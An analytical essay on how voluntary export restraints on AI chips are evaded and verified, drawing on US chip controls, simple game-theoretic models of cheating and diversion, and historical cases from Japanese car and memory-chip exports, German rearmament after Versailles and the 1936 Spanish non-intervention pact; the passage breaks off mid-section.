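# How voluntary export restraints on AI chips are evaded, and what it would take to verify them

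## What a voluntary export restraint is and how AI chips reach their users

A voluntary export restraint is a promise by a government or a company to limit its own exports, with no binding legal duty to do so. The term comes from trade policy. In 1981 Japan agreed, under heavy American pressure, to send no more than 1.68 million cars a year to the United States, and other governments made similar deals over textiles and steel. Arms suppliers have also promised to limit exports of missile technology. AI chips, the processors that companies buy by the thousand to train and run large AI models, seem well suited to such a promise because firms in the United States and a few allied countries control most of the supply.

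An export control, unlike a voluntary restraint, is a legally binding rule that forbids certain exports or requires a licence for them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on civilian technology with military uses. A company that breaks a BIS rule faces fines, and its staff may face arrest. The consequences of breaking a voluntary restraint depend on how the company's customers, its government and the press respond.

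### Promises, laws and checks

Verification is separate from legal force. It means gathering information, independent of the promiser's word, that shows whether the promiser is keeping the restraint. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, define it as obtaining information that settles "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has violated export controls. Their definition requires more confidence but less independence, since they let the exporting company carry out some of the checks itself. That may be enough for a law backed by penalties, but for a bare promise it is close to circular, because the promiser would be vouching for itself.

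All four combinations of legal force and checking exist.

- **Voluntary and unverified.** The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of supplier states, coordinate their export policies by political understanding and have no inspectors to see whether the others comply. Limits that a chip designer such as Nvidia sets on its own sales, beyond what the law demands, belong here too unless an outsider can check them.
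- **Voluntary and verified.** American customs officers could count Japanese cars as they came off the ships, so Washington did not have to take Tokyo's number on trust.
- **Compulsory and verified.** Since January 2026 BIS has considered licences for China for the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States first tests the chips against the permitted specifications. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), written by the research arm of the US Congress, sets out the arrangement. The test establishes what the chip is. It gives no information about where the chip goes afterwards.
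- **Compulsory and unverified.** US law forbids a foreign reseller to pass a restricted chip on to a buyer in China without a licence, but as Avellar and Grunewald point out, following chips that a foreign company owns may be impractical unless its government cooperates. This is a matter of degree, because BIS does make some end-use checks (visits or inquiries to confirm that goods are where the buyer declared). It has had trouble making them in China.

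Three parties can defeat a restraint. The first is the government that made the promise, which can cheat or change its mind. In August 2025 the United States approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 in exchange for 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there as well. The United States was changing its own rules, so this was not evasion, but a third country that had been counting on American restraint would still have seen the chips sold to China.

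When a government promises to restrain exports, its companies can break the rules it sets, or follow them to the letter and sell something almost as good. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, broke the rules and pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021. Nvidia instead redesigned chips for China to stay within the rules.

A voluntary restraint doesn't cover buyers and middlemen whom the government does not control and who never agreed to it. A US export control does, at least on paper, because American jurisdiction follows the goods abroad. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but putting one on trial takes an indictment and an extradition.

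### From designer to cloud customer

An AI chip begins as a design file. The designer, usually Nvidia, sends the file to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. A foundry knows how many chips it has made and which customer ordered them, but it may not know whom the customer is acting for. The Congressional Research Service reports that Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List (the Bureau of Industry and Security's register of foreign firms that need special licences), used design firms as go-betweens to have its Ascend AI chips made at TSMC. In January 2025 the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer has approved or authorised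 status, or they can rebut the presumption in one of the ways the rule permits.

The packaging firm assembles and tests the chips, and knows how many passed and where it shipped them. Customers buy the chips directly from the designer, through distributors and resellers, or from a server maker such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which builds them into complete machines. A server maker has the serial numbers and the name of its first buyer. If that buyer runs the data centre, the server maker knows where the chips were delivered, but may not know if they are moved later.

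Often the buyer is a distributor. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few big distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics) and say that these rarely deal with end customers. They sell to resellers, which are smaller firms scattered across the world. The distributor knows the reseller, and the reseller knows its own buyer, or at least a name and a delivery address, but nothing automatically passes that information back up the chain. When Reuters asked about restricted chips that had turned up in China, Dell replied that it requires its distributors and resellers to obey export rules and acts if it becomes aware of a breach. TechRadar's *China somehow got its hands on advanced Nvidia chips, despite the sanctions* includes the reply and a comment from Daniel Gerkin, a trade lawyer, on the difficulty of tracking goods from one vendor to the next.

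The legal standard is close to "if we become aware". Nvidia and the server makers are responsible for what a reseller does with the chips only if they have "knowledge" that it means to divert them (move them to a place, buyer or use that the restraint excludes). Warning signs in a deal create a duty to ask questions, and an exporter may not deliberately avoid finding out. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes the duty more strongly, as one to trace end users down the supply chain, and still finds gaps in enforcement at the intermediaries. The two accounts seem compatible, because exporters must ask questions but a reseller can satisfy them with a plausible answer.

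The data-centre operator knows best which chips are on site, since its staff can inspect the racks, but it has had little duty to report them. Avellar and Grunewald explain that licence applications and export filings show BIS cumulative shipments, not what a building currently holds, and that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Data centres with a special pre-approved status had to keep such logs and report twice a year. The November 2026 rule abolished that status, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

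The last user in the chain is the cloud customer, who rents time on a chip over a network. The operator knows who holds the account but may not know who the account holder is working for. Knowing the chip's location is not much help at this step, because the chip can be in Malaysia, as listed in its export papers, while a company in Beijing uses it. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS advised for years that supplying computing capacity fell outside its rules because the supplier ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could therefore apparently rent them abroad.

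### How to measure a chip

The US rules rate chips by total processing performance, or TPP: the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (how many binary digits each number takes up). Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800.

Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. The H100 performs about half as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, but each number is twice as long, so the product is about the same.

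TPP adds up across chips, so a regulator can set a limit for a whole building. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for the computing that a data centre provides to companies from China and certain other countries. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. This agrees with the "about 750" that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

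Researchers more often count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the chips that sources had alleged to be diverted or missing by the end of 2025 at almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips could be much higher or lower.

Neither unit measures memory or the links between chips, though both are important. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from a Washington think tank, explains that a fast processor sits idle when data reaches it too slowly. The H20 has fewer cores than the H100, but its fast memory suits it to running finished models, so its TPP understates how useful it is for that work.

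### US rules since October 2022

The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it reached both 4,800 on the scale now called TPP and 600 gigabytes a second on its link to other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded the first limit and reached the second. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China by slowing the link. The Congressional Research Service gives the new speed as 400 gigabytes a second for both chips, while CSIS gives 400 for the A800 and 300 for the H800, all below the limit. The sales were lawful, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut line, "I'm going to control it the very next day," but BIS took about a year to control these two chips.

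The October 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. It kept 4,800 TPP as the limit for all chips and added a limit of 1,600 for dense ones, although CSIS describes the limit as falling from 4,800 to 1,600. Nvidia again designed new chips to fit the limits.

| Date | What the US government did | Nvidia's chips for China | Source |
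|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for the A100, H100 and similar chips | A800, H800 | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2023 | Added the A800 and H800; extended the controls to 43 more countries | H20, L20, L2 | CSIS |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory; put 140 more firms on the Entity List | No new design | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and the due diligence rule for foundries | No new design | Congressional Research Service |
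| Spring 2025 | Required a licence for the H20; announced the end of the Diffusion Rule | Work on the B30 and B40 | Congressional Research Service |
| Summer 2025 | Approved the H20 for China, for 15% of proceeds | H20 | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2026 | Opened case-by-case licensing for the H200, with a laboratory test and a separate 25% import tariff | H200 | Congressional Research Service |
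| November 2026 | Extended licensing to rented computing and to exports to five more countries; formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule | No new design | Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) |

Every measure in that table is compulsory, and most of the evidence about diverted AI chips also comes from compulsory controls. That evidence is still relevant to voluntary restraints because, whether Nvidia limits sales to comply with BIS rules or to keep its own promise, its chips pass through the same distributors and resellers, and it becomes less able to track them at the same point. The evidence from redesigned chips applies most directly, because the redesigns were legal and so did not depend on weak enforcement. A voluntary restraint with a numerical limit likewise encourages companies to design chips that fall just under it.

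Leakage through middlemen under export controls is a less exact guide to leakage under a voluntary restraint. A reseller who defies a supplier's restraint risks losing the supplier rather than being prosecuted, so a restraint should leak at least as much as a control with the same coverage and demand. But the coverage would probably differ. If only one company holds back, buyers can go to its rivals instead of to smugglers. Controls also produce licence applications and indictments, whereas a broken restraint may leave no record, so a lack of known breaches would be weak evidence that the restraint had held.

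## Theory of unverified restraint, and its test in the car and chip trade

Suppose that only two countries can make advanced AI chips, and that each has promised the other not to sell any to a third country. The third country will buy from either supplier, and its orders bring in a profit of $4 billion a year, which the suppliers split equally if both sell. Each supplier also values keeping advanced chips out of the third country at $3 billion a year, and loses all of that value once either one sells. These invented numbers give the following yearly payoffs, in billions of dollars.

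| | B abstains | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A sells** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by selling, whether B abstains (4 instead of 3) or sells (2 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both sell and get 2, although both would get 3 if they abstained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here whenever the value of restraint is between half the profit and all of it. A supplier that valued restraint at 5 would keep its promise as long as it believed the other was doing the same, and would sell only if it feared that the other would sell and leave it with nothing.

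A company has less reason than a government to limit exports, because it gets the profit from selling and little of the security benefit from holding back.

### Repetition, reputation and false alarms

The promise can still hold because suppliers decide every year whether to sell. Suppose each abstains until it learns that the other has sold, and then sells every year after that. Cheating gains a supplier 1 this year (4 instead of 3), but if the other notices, the cheat loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). If each supplier values a payoff next year at 90% of the same payoff today, the later losses add up to 9 (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on), so a supplier that was sure to be found out would give up 9 to gain 1.

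If the chance of being found out is p, a government that cheats loses 9p on average, so it keeps its promise when p is at least 1/9, or about 11%. A more impatient government needs closer watching. If it values next year's payoff at half of today's, its future losses add up to just 1, and only certain detection will deter it.

The 11% figure assumes that B never mistakes an honest supplier for a cheat. With chips, B might often do so, because chips found in the third country may have been sold by A or diverted by a reseller against A's wishes. If there is a 10% chance each year that B wrongly blames A and the deal collapses, the chance of B blaming a real cheat has to rise to about 31%. It has to be higher because restraint is less valuable when it will probably break down anyway, and because honesty no longer fully protects A from punishment.

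Reputation works in a similar way but involves more parties. Other governments may be less willing to make deals with a government that breaks its word over chips, and a company that does so may lose its regulators' trust. But these consequences follow only if the cheating is discovered. An unverifiable promise is also unfair to honest suppliers, which cannot earn a reputation for honesty because they look exactly like careful cheats.

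### When diversion pays

Resellers never made the promise, and their decision is simpler. Let g be a reseller's gain from diverting a consignment, L its loss if the authorities or the supplier catch it, and q the chance that they do. On average it makes

(1 − q)g − qL,

which is positive when q is below g/(g + L).

If chips cost 100 and resell for 150, the premium is 50%. If the reseller loses only the goods when caught, L is 100 and the threshold is 50/150, so enforcers would have to stop one consignment in three to make the trade unprofitable. If fines, prison and lost business raise L to 1,000, ten times the cost of the goods, the threshold falls to 50/1,050, or about 5%. Heavier penalties can therefore make up for a shortage of inspectors if the reseller believes the penalties will be imposed.

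Diversion is hard to deter under a voluntary restraint, because a reseller that is caught loses only its supplier. If starting again under a new name costs the reseller 10, the threshold is 50/60, so diversion pays unless the supplier catches more than five consignments in six.

When a restraint works better, fewer chips get through and the premium on them rises, so the reseller will accept a greater risk. At a premium of 100%, the threshold rises from one-third to one-half. Reported black-market prices therefore help in estimating how much enforcement a restraint needs. A risk-averse reseller would stop at a lower risk than the formula implies, because the formula counts only average profit.

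### Why governments resist inspection

Both calculations suggest that restraint needs more inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments often refuse it. In their model one state could arm in secret and another watches it. The states bargain repeatedly over a dispute, and the watching state can reward the other for not arming. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds within one period with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when the arming state opens itself to monitoring. The arming state keeps a deal if

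δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here δ is the weight on the next period's payoffs, S is the surplus the deal creates for both sides, W is what conflict would be worth to the arming state once it had new weapons, and V is that state's payoff when punished. The left-hand side is the largest reward the watching state can offer, multiplied by the chance that a cheater forfeits it, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. Better monitoring raises only the left-hand side, so a deal holds once τ reaches some minimum level.

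But there may also be a maximum. Inspectors who look for banned weapons also learn where the bases are, how capable the other forces are and perhaps who might join a coup. If they learn enough, the inspecting state will do better by attacking or building up its own arms than by keeping the deal. When the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat.

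The paper's clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count from outside, but not armies or air forces, where Britain feared that inspectors would find its weaknesses. These cases involved treaty limits or, for Iraq, demands imposed after a lost war. The argument also applies to voluntary restraints because the model has no court to enforce agreements, so a treaty, like a bare promise, holds only if the other side can detect cheating and respond.

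Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse when the restricted item is small, quick to deploy and hard to tell from civilian goods, and AI chips are all of these. They expect it to be milder when civilian firms own the sites in a country with a free press. Inspectors in a commercial data centre might learn who its customers are and how it guards their data, which would be awkward but hardly a threat to the state. In a military data centre they could learn much more. Inspecting the seller could also expose commercial secrets, since a rival supplier could learn from the sales records who the customers are and what they pay. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point to a further difficulty, that states want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones.

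The model makes two assumptions that suit warships better than chips. It assumes that inspection costs almost nothing compared with arms, which is doubtful when the goods are scattered among many private owners. It also assumes there are no false alarms, though the supplier game showed that they can make a promise much harder to sustain.

### The 1981 limit on Japanese cars

Japan announced its limit on car exports to the United States on 1 May 1981, for up to three years. Feenstra (1984), in *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81*, notes that eleven days later a Senate committee was due to work on a bill for a compulsory quota of 1.6 million cars. Japan's ceiling, including separate allowances for utility vehicles and for Puerto Rico, was 1,832,500 vehicles for the year from April 1981. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) gave each manufacturer a fixed share.

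American statistics show imports of about 1,833,300 vehicles that year, 9% fewer than the year before. So Japan kept almost exactly to this voluntary but verified restraint.

The cars changed because the limit applied to their number rather than their value. Suppose one model costs $5,000 and another $10,000, and scarcity lets the manufacturer add $1,000 to the price of each. The cheaper car's price rises by 20% and the other's by only 10%, so the more expensive car becomes relatively better value. Manufacturers also have a reason to make each car they are allowed to ship more valuable.

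Feenstra tested this on 22 Japanese models by estimating how much of each price reflected features such as weight and horsepower. The average price rose by 19.8% from 1980 to 1981. He treated the 11.4% rise in the price of small American cars as general inflation and attributed the remaining 8.4 percentage points to the restraint. Better quality accounted for 5.3 of those points, or about two thirds, and the other 3.1 were an increase in price for the same quality. Imports of expensive models such as the Toyota Cressida and the Datsun 810 Maxima grew while total imports fell, and the Maxima now came with air conditioning and an automatic gearbox as standard. He estimated that the restraint created between 5,600 and 11,100 American jobs in its first year, when car makers had laid off more than 200,000 workers.

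Levinsohn, Berry and Pakes (1999), in *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles*, studied the policy's effects through 1990 and put the loss to American buyers at about $13.1 billion and the revenue an equivalent tariff would have raised at $11.2 billion. They found that the restraint raised prices significantly only from 1986. Feenstra found an effect in the first year, but his figure depends on small American cars being the right comparison. If the later study is right, Japanese manufacturers gave up little by keeping their promise in the early years, so their good record then is weaker evidence that a promise will hold when there is a strong incentive to break it.

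Nvidia instead redesigned its chips for China to be less powerful, because the US rules limited the power of each chip and not the number sold. A limit on the number of chips would encourage suppliers to make each one as powerful as possible. A cap on total TPP would prevent both responses, though suppliers could still improve the memory and the links between chips.

The limit also applied only to cars shipped from Japan. A Honda built in Ohio did not count towards it, and during the 1980s the Japanese manufacturers built factories in the United States, some of them in joint ventures with American firms. City Journal's *Lessons from Protectionism Past* quotes supporters who credit the limit with 26,600 new assembly jobs, though the article itself is sceptical of the benefits. American politicians had reason to welcome the factories, but the exemption left a large, legal loophole for selling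 Americans more Japanese-brand cars.

### The 1986 semiconductor arrangement

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies dominated the world market for DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers. American chip makers accused them of dumping, or selling abroad below a fair price. Facing heavy antidumping duties, Japan agreed in July 1986 to stop the dumping and to help foreign firms win a larger share of its chip market. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) gives a detailed history of the deal, which treated exports to the United States very differently from exports elsewhere.

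Each Japanese exporter reported its costs and American sales to the US Commerce Department, which set a minimum price for that company's US sales every quarter. These undertakings suspended the antidumping cases, so exporters had good reason to keep them. This part of the deal was close to compulsory, and the Commerce Department had the data to check compliance.

For sales to other countries, Japan promised only to "monitor, as appropriate, costs and export prices". MITI later denied having any duty to prevent dumping in those markets. This commitment was voluntary in substance, and its only regular monitor was MITI, the ministry that had made it.

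By early 1987, according to Irwin, dumping in the United States had stopped, but American chip makers were still complaining about dumping in third countries. The companies, the chips and the ministry were the same in both cases, so few historical cases come as close to comparing a checked restraint with an unchecked one. The comparison isn't clean, because the United States also controlled its own border and mattered more to Japan than most other markets did.

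The leaks occurred partly because MITI had no legal power to make companies cut production, although uncooperative firms could face unexpected delays in getting export licences. The Japanese arm of Texas Instruments, an American company, was reportedly among the least cooperative. Traders also had a reason to buy chips in Japan and ship them abroad because, as the trade bulletin SUNS (1987) reported, chips sold there for much less than the minimum export price.

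Some of the chips apparently still reached the United States. Irwin repeats stories of traders who bought chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them over the border. A car boot reportedly held about 25,000 chips, so at a price difference of $2 a chip, one trip could bring in up to $50,000 before expenses. These are only anecdotes, but they fit the diversion condition. The first minimum prices had almost doubled the American price of a common DRAM by late September 1986. If the Asian price had not changed, the premium was close to 100%, and a driver who risked only the chips would have made money unless border officers stopped about half the cars.

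The United States got its evidence by espionage. In March 1987 the Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents for Oki Electric, a Japanese manufacturer, into selling DRAMs in Hong Kong below the minimum price, and American officials showed the invoices to the Japanese negotiators. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this was monitoring without the other side's cooperation.

The United States had already given Japan 60 days to show that it was complying. On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed tariffs of 100% on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. His officials attributed $135 million of this to the third-country sales and $165 million to the lack of progress in opening Japan's market. Japanese companies then followed MITI's instructions more closely. The United States lifted $51 million of the sanctions in June and the remaining $84 million for third-country sales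 in November, when it found that Japan was fully complying on that point.

Repeated dealings worked here much as they do in the supplier game, once the United States could show a breach and make it expensive. The choice of targets also mattered, because Washington imposed tariffs on goods made by the same companies that made the chips. According to Irwin, some MITI officials were reportedly pleased, because the tariffs had shown the companies why they should listen to the ministry.

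Manufacturers still found lawful ways around the price rules. In August 1986 Motorola agreed to buy unpackaged chips from Toshiba, assemble them in Malaysia and ship them to the United States, where the minimum prices would not apply to them. Japanese companies also opened chip plants in the United States. A restraint by two suppliers can also fail because of a third, even if both keep their word. Higher world prices helped Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai of South Korea, which were not part of the deal, enter the market sooner. Mills in Hong Kong and India had similarly filled the gap after Japan capped its cotton textile exports to the United States in 1957.

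Trade law then weakened the monitoring. The European Community, whose members were paying more for chips, complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on world trade. A GATT panel decided that export rules enforcing a minimum price broke the treaty, and that government measures could count against Japan even where they included guidance with no legal force (Porges, 2017, *Japan—Trade in Semi-Conductors*). Japan responded by collecting export prices only after the chips had left the country, when the checks could still support a punishment but could no longer stop a shipment (Raghavan, 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*). In 1994 governments agreed to phase out protective voluntary export restraints, so a restraint on AI chips would probably have to rely on the treaty's exception for national security.

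### Where the comparison fails

Both of these restraints protected an industry in the importing country. In 1981, the American government wanted fewer Japanese cars and could count them at its own ports. A restraint on AI chips is meant to keep a technology from a rival, so the rival's government wants it to fail. That government will not count the chips for the countries trying to withhold them, and it has a strong reason to help its companies hide them.

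The exporters' incentives also differ. Japanese car makers lost sales but earned more on each car, and after 1986 Japan's chip makers earned large profits from higher prices, an estimated $1.2 billion in 1988 on a single type of DRAM. In effect, the two governments had helped the chip makers run a cartel. A company that refuses to sell AI chips to a country earns nothing there, although it may lose little if it can sell the same chips elsewhere. In this respect, the trade cases make voluntary restraint look easier than it would be for AI chips.

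Some of the mechanisms carry over well because they depend on prices and definitions, not on why governments imposed the restraint. Traders will move goods from a market where prices are low to one where they are high, whatever the reason for the gap. A limit on exports from one country doesn't cover production in another, and a limit on the number of units doesn't restrict their quality.

Restraints on chips can tolerate far less leakage than those on cars, though. If 1% of Japan's quota had slipped past customs in 1981, the extra cars, some 18,000 of them, would have made no difference to American carmakers. The same number of H100s would have more than twenty times the computing power that BIS has set as its threshold for a data centre serving Chinese companies.

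## Historical records of arms restraints evaded through foreign partners, 1919 to 1994

Arms embargoes are more like a restraint on AI chips than the car and memory-chip deals were, because the embargoed country wants the goods and its government will help to get them. Germany's disarmament after 1919 was compulsory, and Allied inspectors checked it until 1927, so it provides a contrast with restraints that rested only on a promise. The 1936 agreement not to arm either side in Spain was a political promise with no observers for its first eight months. The United Nations embargo on South Africa was voluntary from 1963 and mandatory from 1977, which allows a comparison of how the same buyer fared under each.

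### Germany under the Versailles Treaty

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade Germany to have tanks, submarines or an air force. Article 168 allowed arms production only in factories that the Allies had approved, and Article 170 banned the import and export of arms. *Transcript for NMT 10* (Harvard Law School Library, 1947) records American prosecutors going through these terms as they opened their case against managers of Krupp, the steel and arms firm. The Allies had licensed Krupp to make only one kind of weapon, guns with a calibre above 17 centimetres.

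Three Inter-Allied Control Commissions, for land, sea and air, checked that Germany complied with the Treaty of Versailles. They could demand documents, take delivery of weapons and supervise the destruction of machinery. But the treaty put them in charge only of clauses that had a deadline (Burns and Urquidi 1968, *Disarmament in Perspective*). The bans on trading arms and on sending military missions abroad were permanent, and it was never quite clear who should police them. Germany would need to break both bans to rearm with foreign help.

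Inside Germany the inspectors did a great deal of damage. Krupp's directors later reported that the firm had lost about 10,000 machines and other heavy installations and more than 800,000 gauges and tools. Krupp's artillery designers complained in an internal history that informers and French officers had left the firm's hands "completely tied". One senior employee lost his job for swapping the number on a gun barrel to save it.

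The designers exaggerated, since their own history records that Krupp and the Defence Ministry agreed in January 1922 to keep developing guns of 17 centimetres and below. They called this a gentlemen's agreement and avoided an official contract. In July 1925, while the inspectors were still in the country, Krupp and the army opened a design office in Berlin under the name Koch and Kienzle, which was much easier to hide than a gun factory.

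Inspectors also had trouble telling military goods from civilian ones. Burns and Urquidi quote the general in charge of the armaments inspectors, who decided which rifle factories were military even though the machinery for sporting and military rifles was "practically the same".

#### Submarines, aircraft and guns abroad

Krupp's Germania shipyard sold submarine blueprints to Japan in 1920 with the German Admiralty's approval, and the shipyard's chief submarine designer supervised construction at the Kawasaki yard. In 1922 Germania and two other German shipbuilders set up a Dutch company, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS, roughly "engineering office for shipbuilding"). It was Dutch mainly on paper until 1925, when it moved from Kiel to The Hague. According to a Krupp memorandum, its purpose was to preserve and develop Germany's experience with submarines. Krupp kept its connection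 to the company secret.

IvS sold designs to foreign navies and shipyards, which paid for work that kept the German designers in practice. Several of the boats later served as models for German ones.

| Boats designed by IvS | Where yards built them | When | Related German type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two for Turkey | Netherlands | 1920s | None directly |
| Three of the *Vetehinen* class, for Finland | Turku, Finland | Late 1920s and early 1930s | Type VII |
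| *E-1*, which Turkey bought in 1935 | Cádiz, Spain | 1929–30 | Type I |
| *Vesikko*, for Finland | Turku, Finland | 1931–33 | Type II |

Germany moved work on aircraft and tanks to the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go. *Sowing the Wind*, by the historian Ian Johnson in War on the Rocks, describes the arrangement using Russian and German archives. The German army first hoped that German firms would manufacture banned weapons in Soviet factories, but most of these ventures failed, and a large Junkers aircraft plant near Moscow lost a lot of money. Shared bases for testing and training worked much better. Nearly 1,000 German airmen, mechanics and engineers lived at the Lipetsk airfield over the years, and all seven German aircraft manufacturers sent prototypes there. At Kama, a tank school near Kazan, engineers from Krupp, Daimler and M.A.N. tested designs that led to the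 Panzer I to IV, which made up most of Germany's tanks in the Second World War. In return, Soviet officers got training and technology.

According to *Long-Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018), the German military hid its use of the base at Lipetsk by formally discharging the officers it sent there, flying aircraft in as "mail planes" and padding other items in the state budget to pay for the base. German pilots could train on fighters kept abroad, much as a company in Beijing can use chips in a Malaysian data centre.

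Krupp licensed some of its gun designs to Bofors, a Swedish manufacturer. Bofors gave Krupp's staff access to its works at all times and took over Dutch and Danish orders that the treaty prevented Krupp from filling. German officers watched the firing tests. The contract ended in 1935, when Sweden passed an ordinary statute barring foreign capital from its arms firms. The Allied inspectors had no power to close this route, and by the time Sweden did, Germany was rearming openly and hardly needed it.

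#### Exposure without a response

Gordon counts more than 800 inspections in six weeks of 1924. The sites often had warning, because the Allies had let the German army set up a liaison office, which obstructed the inspectors. Inspectors also wasted time on rumours, including one about prams that could be reassembled as machine guns. The French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 had already stopped inspections for almost two years.

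The owner of Junkers, angry about his losses, exposed the German military's work in the Soviet Union by leaking details to members of the German parliament. The *Manchester Guardian* published the story on 3 December 1926. The German government fell, but the military later expanded its Soviet bases. Less than two months after the story appeared, the Allies withdrew their military commission, even though its final report said that Germany had never disarmed and had never intended to.

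Gordon partly attributes the weak response to the lack of a single conclusive proof. Johnson puts more weight on politics, arguing that British leaders sympathised with Germany and that France lacked the power to act alone. Johnson's explanation seems better, since a seven-line newspaper headline had reported secret munitions from Russia. In the supplier game, a cheat loses only if the other side notices and acts, and here the Allies noticed but responded weakly. From 1927 the League of Nations was supposed to take over verification, but Burns and Urquidi found that it never inspected anything in Germany and that no government asked it to, so the restraint remained compulsory but unverified.

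It is also hard to say who in Germany was breaking the promise. The navy's secret history, Schuessler's *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919* (1937), has a chapter on rearmament hidden from the government from 1923 to 1927. But Joseph Wirth, the Chancellor in 1921 and 1922, later boasted to Krupp that he had used state money to help preserve the company's arms technology. Even when ministers make a promise to a foreign government sincerely, their country's army or companies may therefore break it.

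#### What the treaty still achieved

After the Treaty of Versailles took effect in 1920, the German navy commissioned no submarines until 29 June 1935, three and a half months after Hitler renounced the treaty's military limits. By 1 October it had twelve. The treaty had kept Germany from having submarines without making it much slower to build them once it was free to do so.

The commissioning dates are firmer evidence than Krupp's or the navy's claims about their secret work, since both had reasons to overstate how much it contributed. Krupp's claim that it had spent several hundred million marks keeping its arms expertise alive comes from a 1940 request for higher prices. Admiral Raeder, the navy's former commander, testified that Schuessler wrote his history because critics had accused the navy of doing too little after 1933 (Harvard Law School Library, *Transcript for IMT*, 1946). Even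 so, the preface to the history, which an American prosecutor read to the court, includes the admission that such plans succeed "only to a small degree" without the whole nation behind them (reproduced in PHDN, 1945).

For AI chips, this suggests that checks on stocks and factories inside one country would miss design work and computing done elsewhere. The comparison is weaker on how quickly a country could break out of a restraint. Several countries could build a submarine hull in the 1930s, but very few factories anywhere can make a leading AI chip, so a country that had kept its chip designers in practice would still need a factory able to make their chips.

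### The Non-Intervention Agreement on Spain

In July 1936 part of the Spanish army, soon led by General Franco, rebelled against the Republic's elected government. France and Britain feared that the war would spread, so they persuaded other governments to promise not to send arms to either side. By the end of the summer 27 states had joined, including Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union. Each government issued its own declaration, some with conditions, rather than signing a treaty, so the restraint was voluntary in almost the same sense as export restraints on AI chips.

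For the first eight months, nobody independently checked compliance with the Non-Intervention Agreement on Spain. A Non-Intervention Committee met in London from September 1936 and heard complaints from its members, who included the governments under suspicion. An observation scheme began in April 1937. It put observers on Spain's land borders and on merchant ships, while British, French, German and Italian warships patrolled the coast.

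The scheme had large gaps. It didn't cover aircraft flown to Spain or ships under the flags of countries outside the agreement. The observers could report a cargo but not confiscate it. Germany and Italy, the rebels' two main suppliers, patrolled the Mediterranean coast that the Republic held, even though they were breaking the promise they were helping to verify. At the end of May, Republican aircraft bombed the German cruiser *Deutschland*, and German warships shelled the town of Almería in retaliation, killing about 20 civilians. Germany and Italy left the patrol for good in June.

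#### Direct deliveries and Polish brokers

Germany and Italy barely used intermediaries. They sent aircraft, weapons and men directly to Franco with little disguise. Gordon describes German servicemen travelling as "volunteers" with false papers and Spanish uniforms. In October 1936 the Soviet Union announced that it would not consider itself more tightly bound than the other members, and it began sending tanks and aircraft to the Republic. This fits the supplier game, in which a supplier gains little by abstaining once it learns that others are selling. But the Soviet government also had its own reasons for helping the Republic, so German and Italian cheating may have been as much an excuse as a motive.

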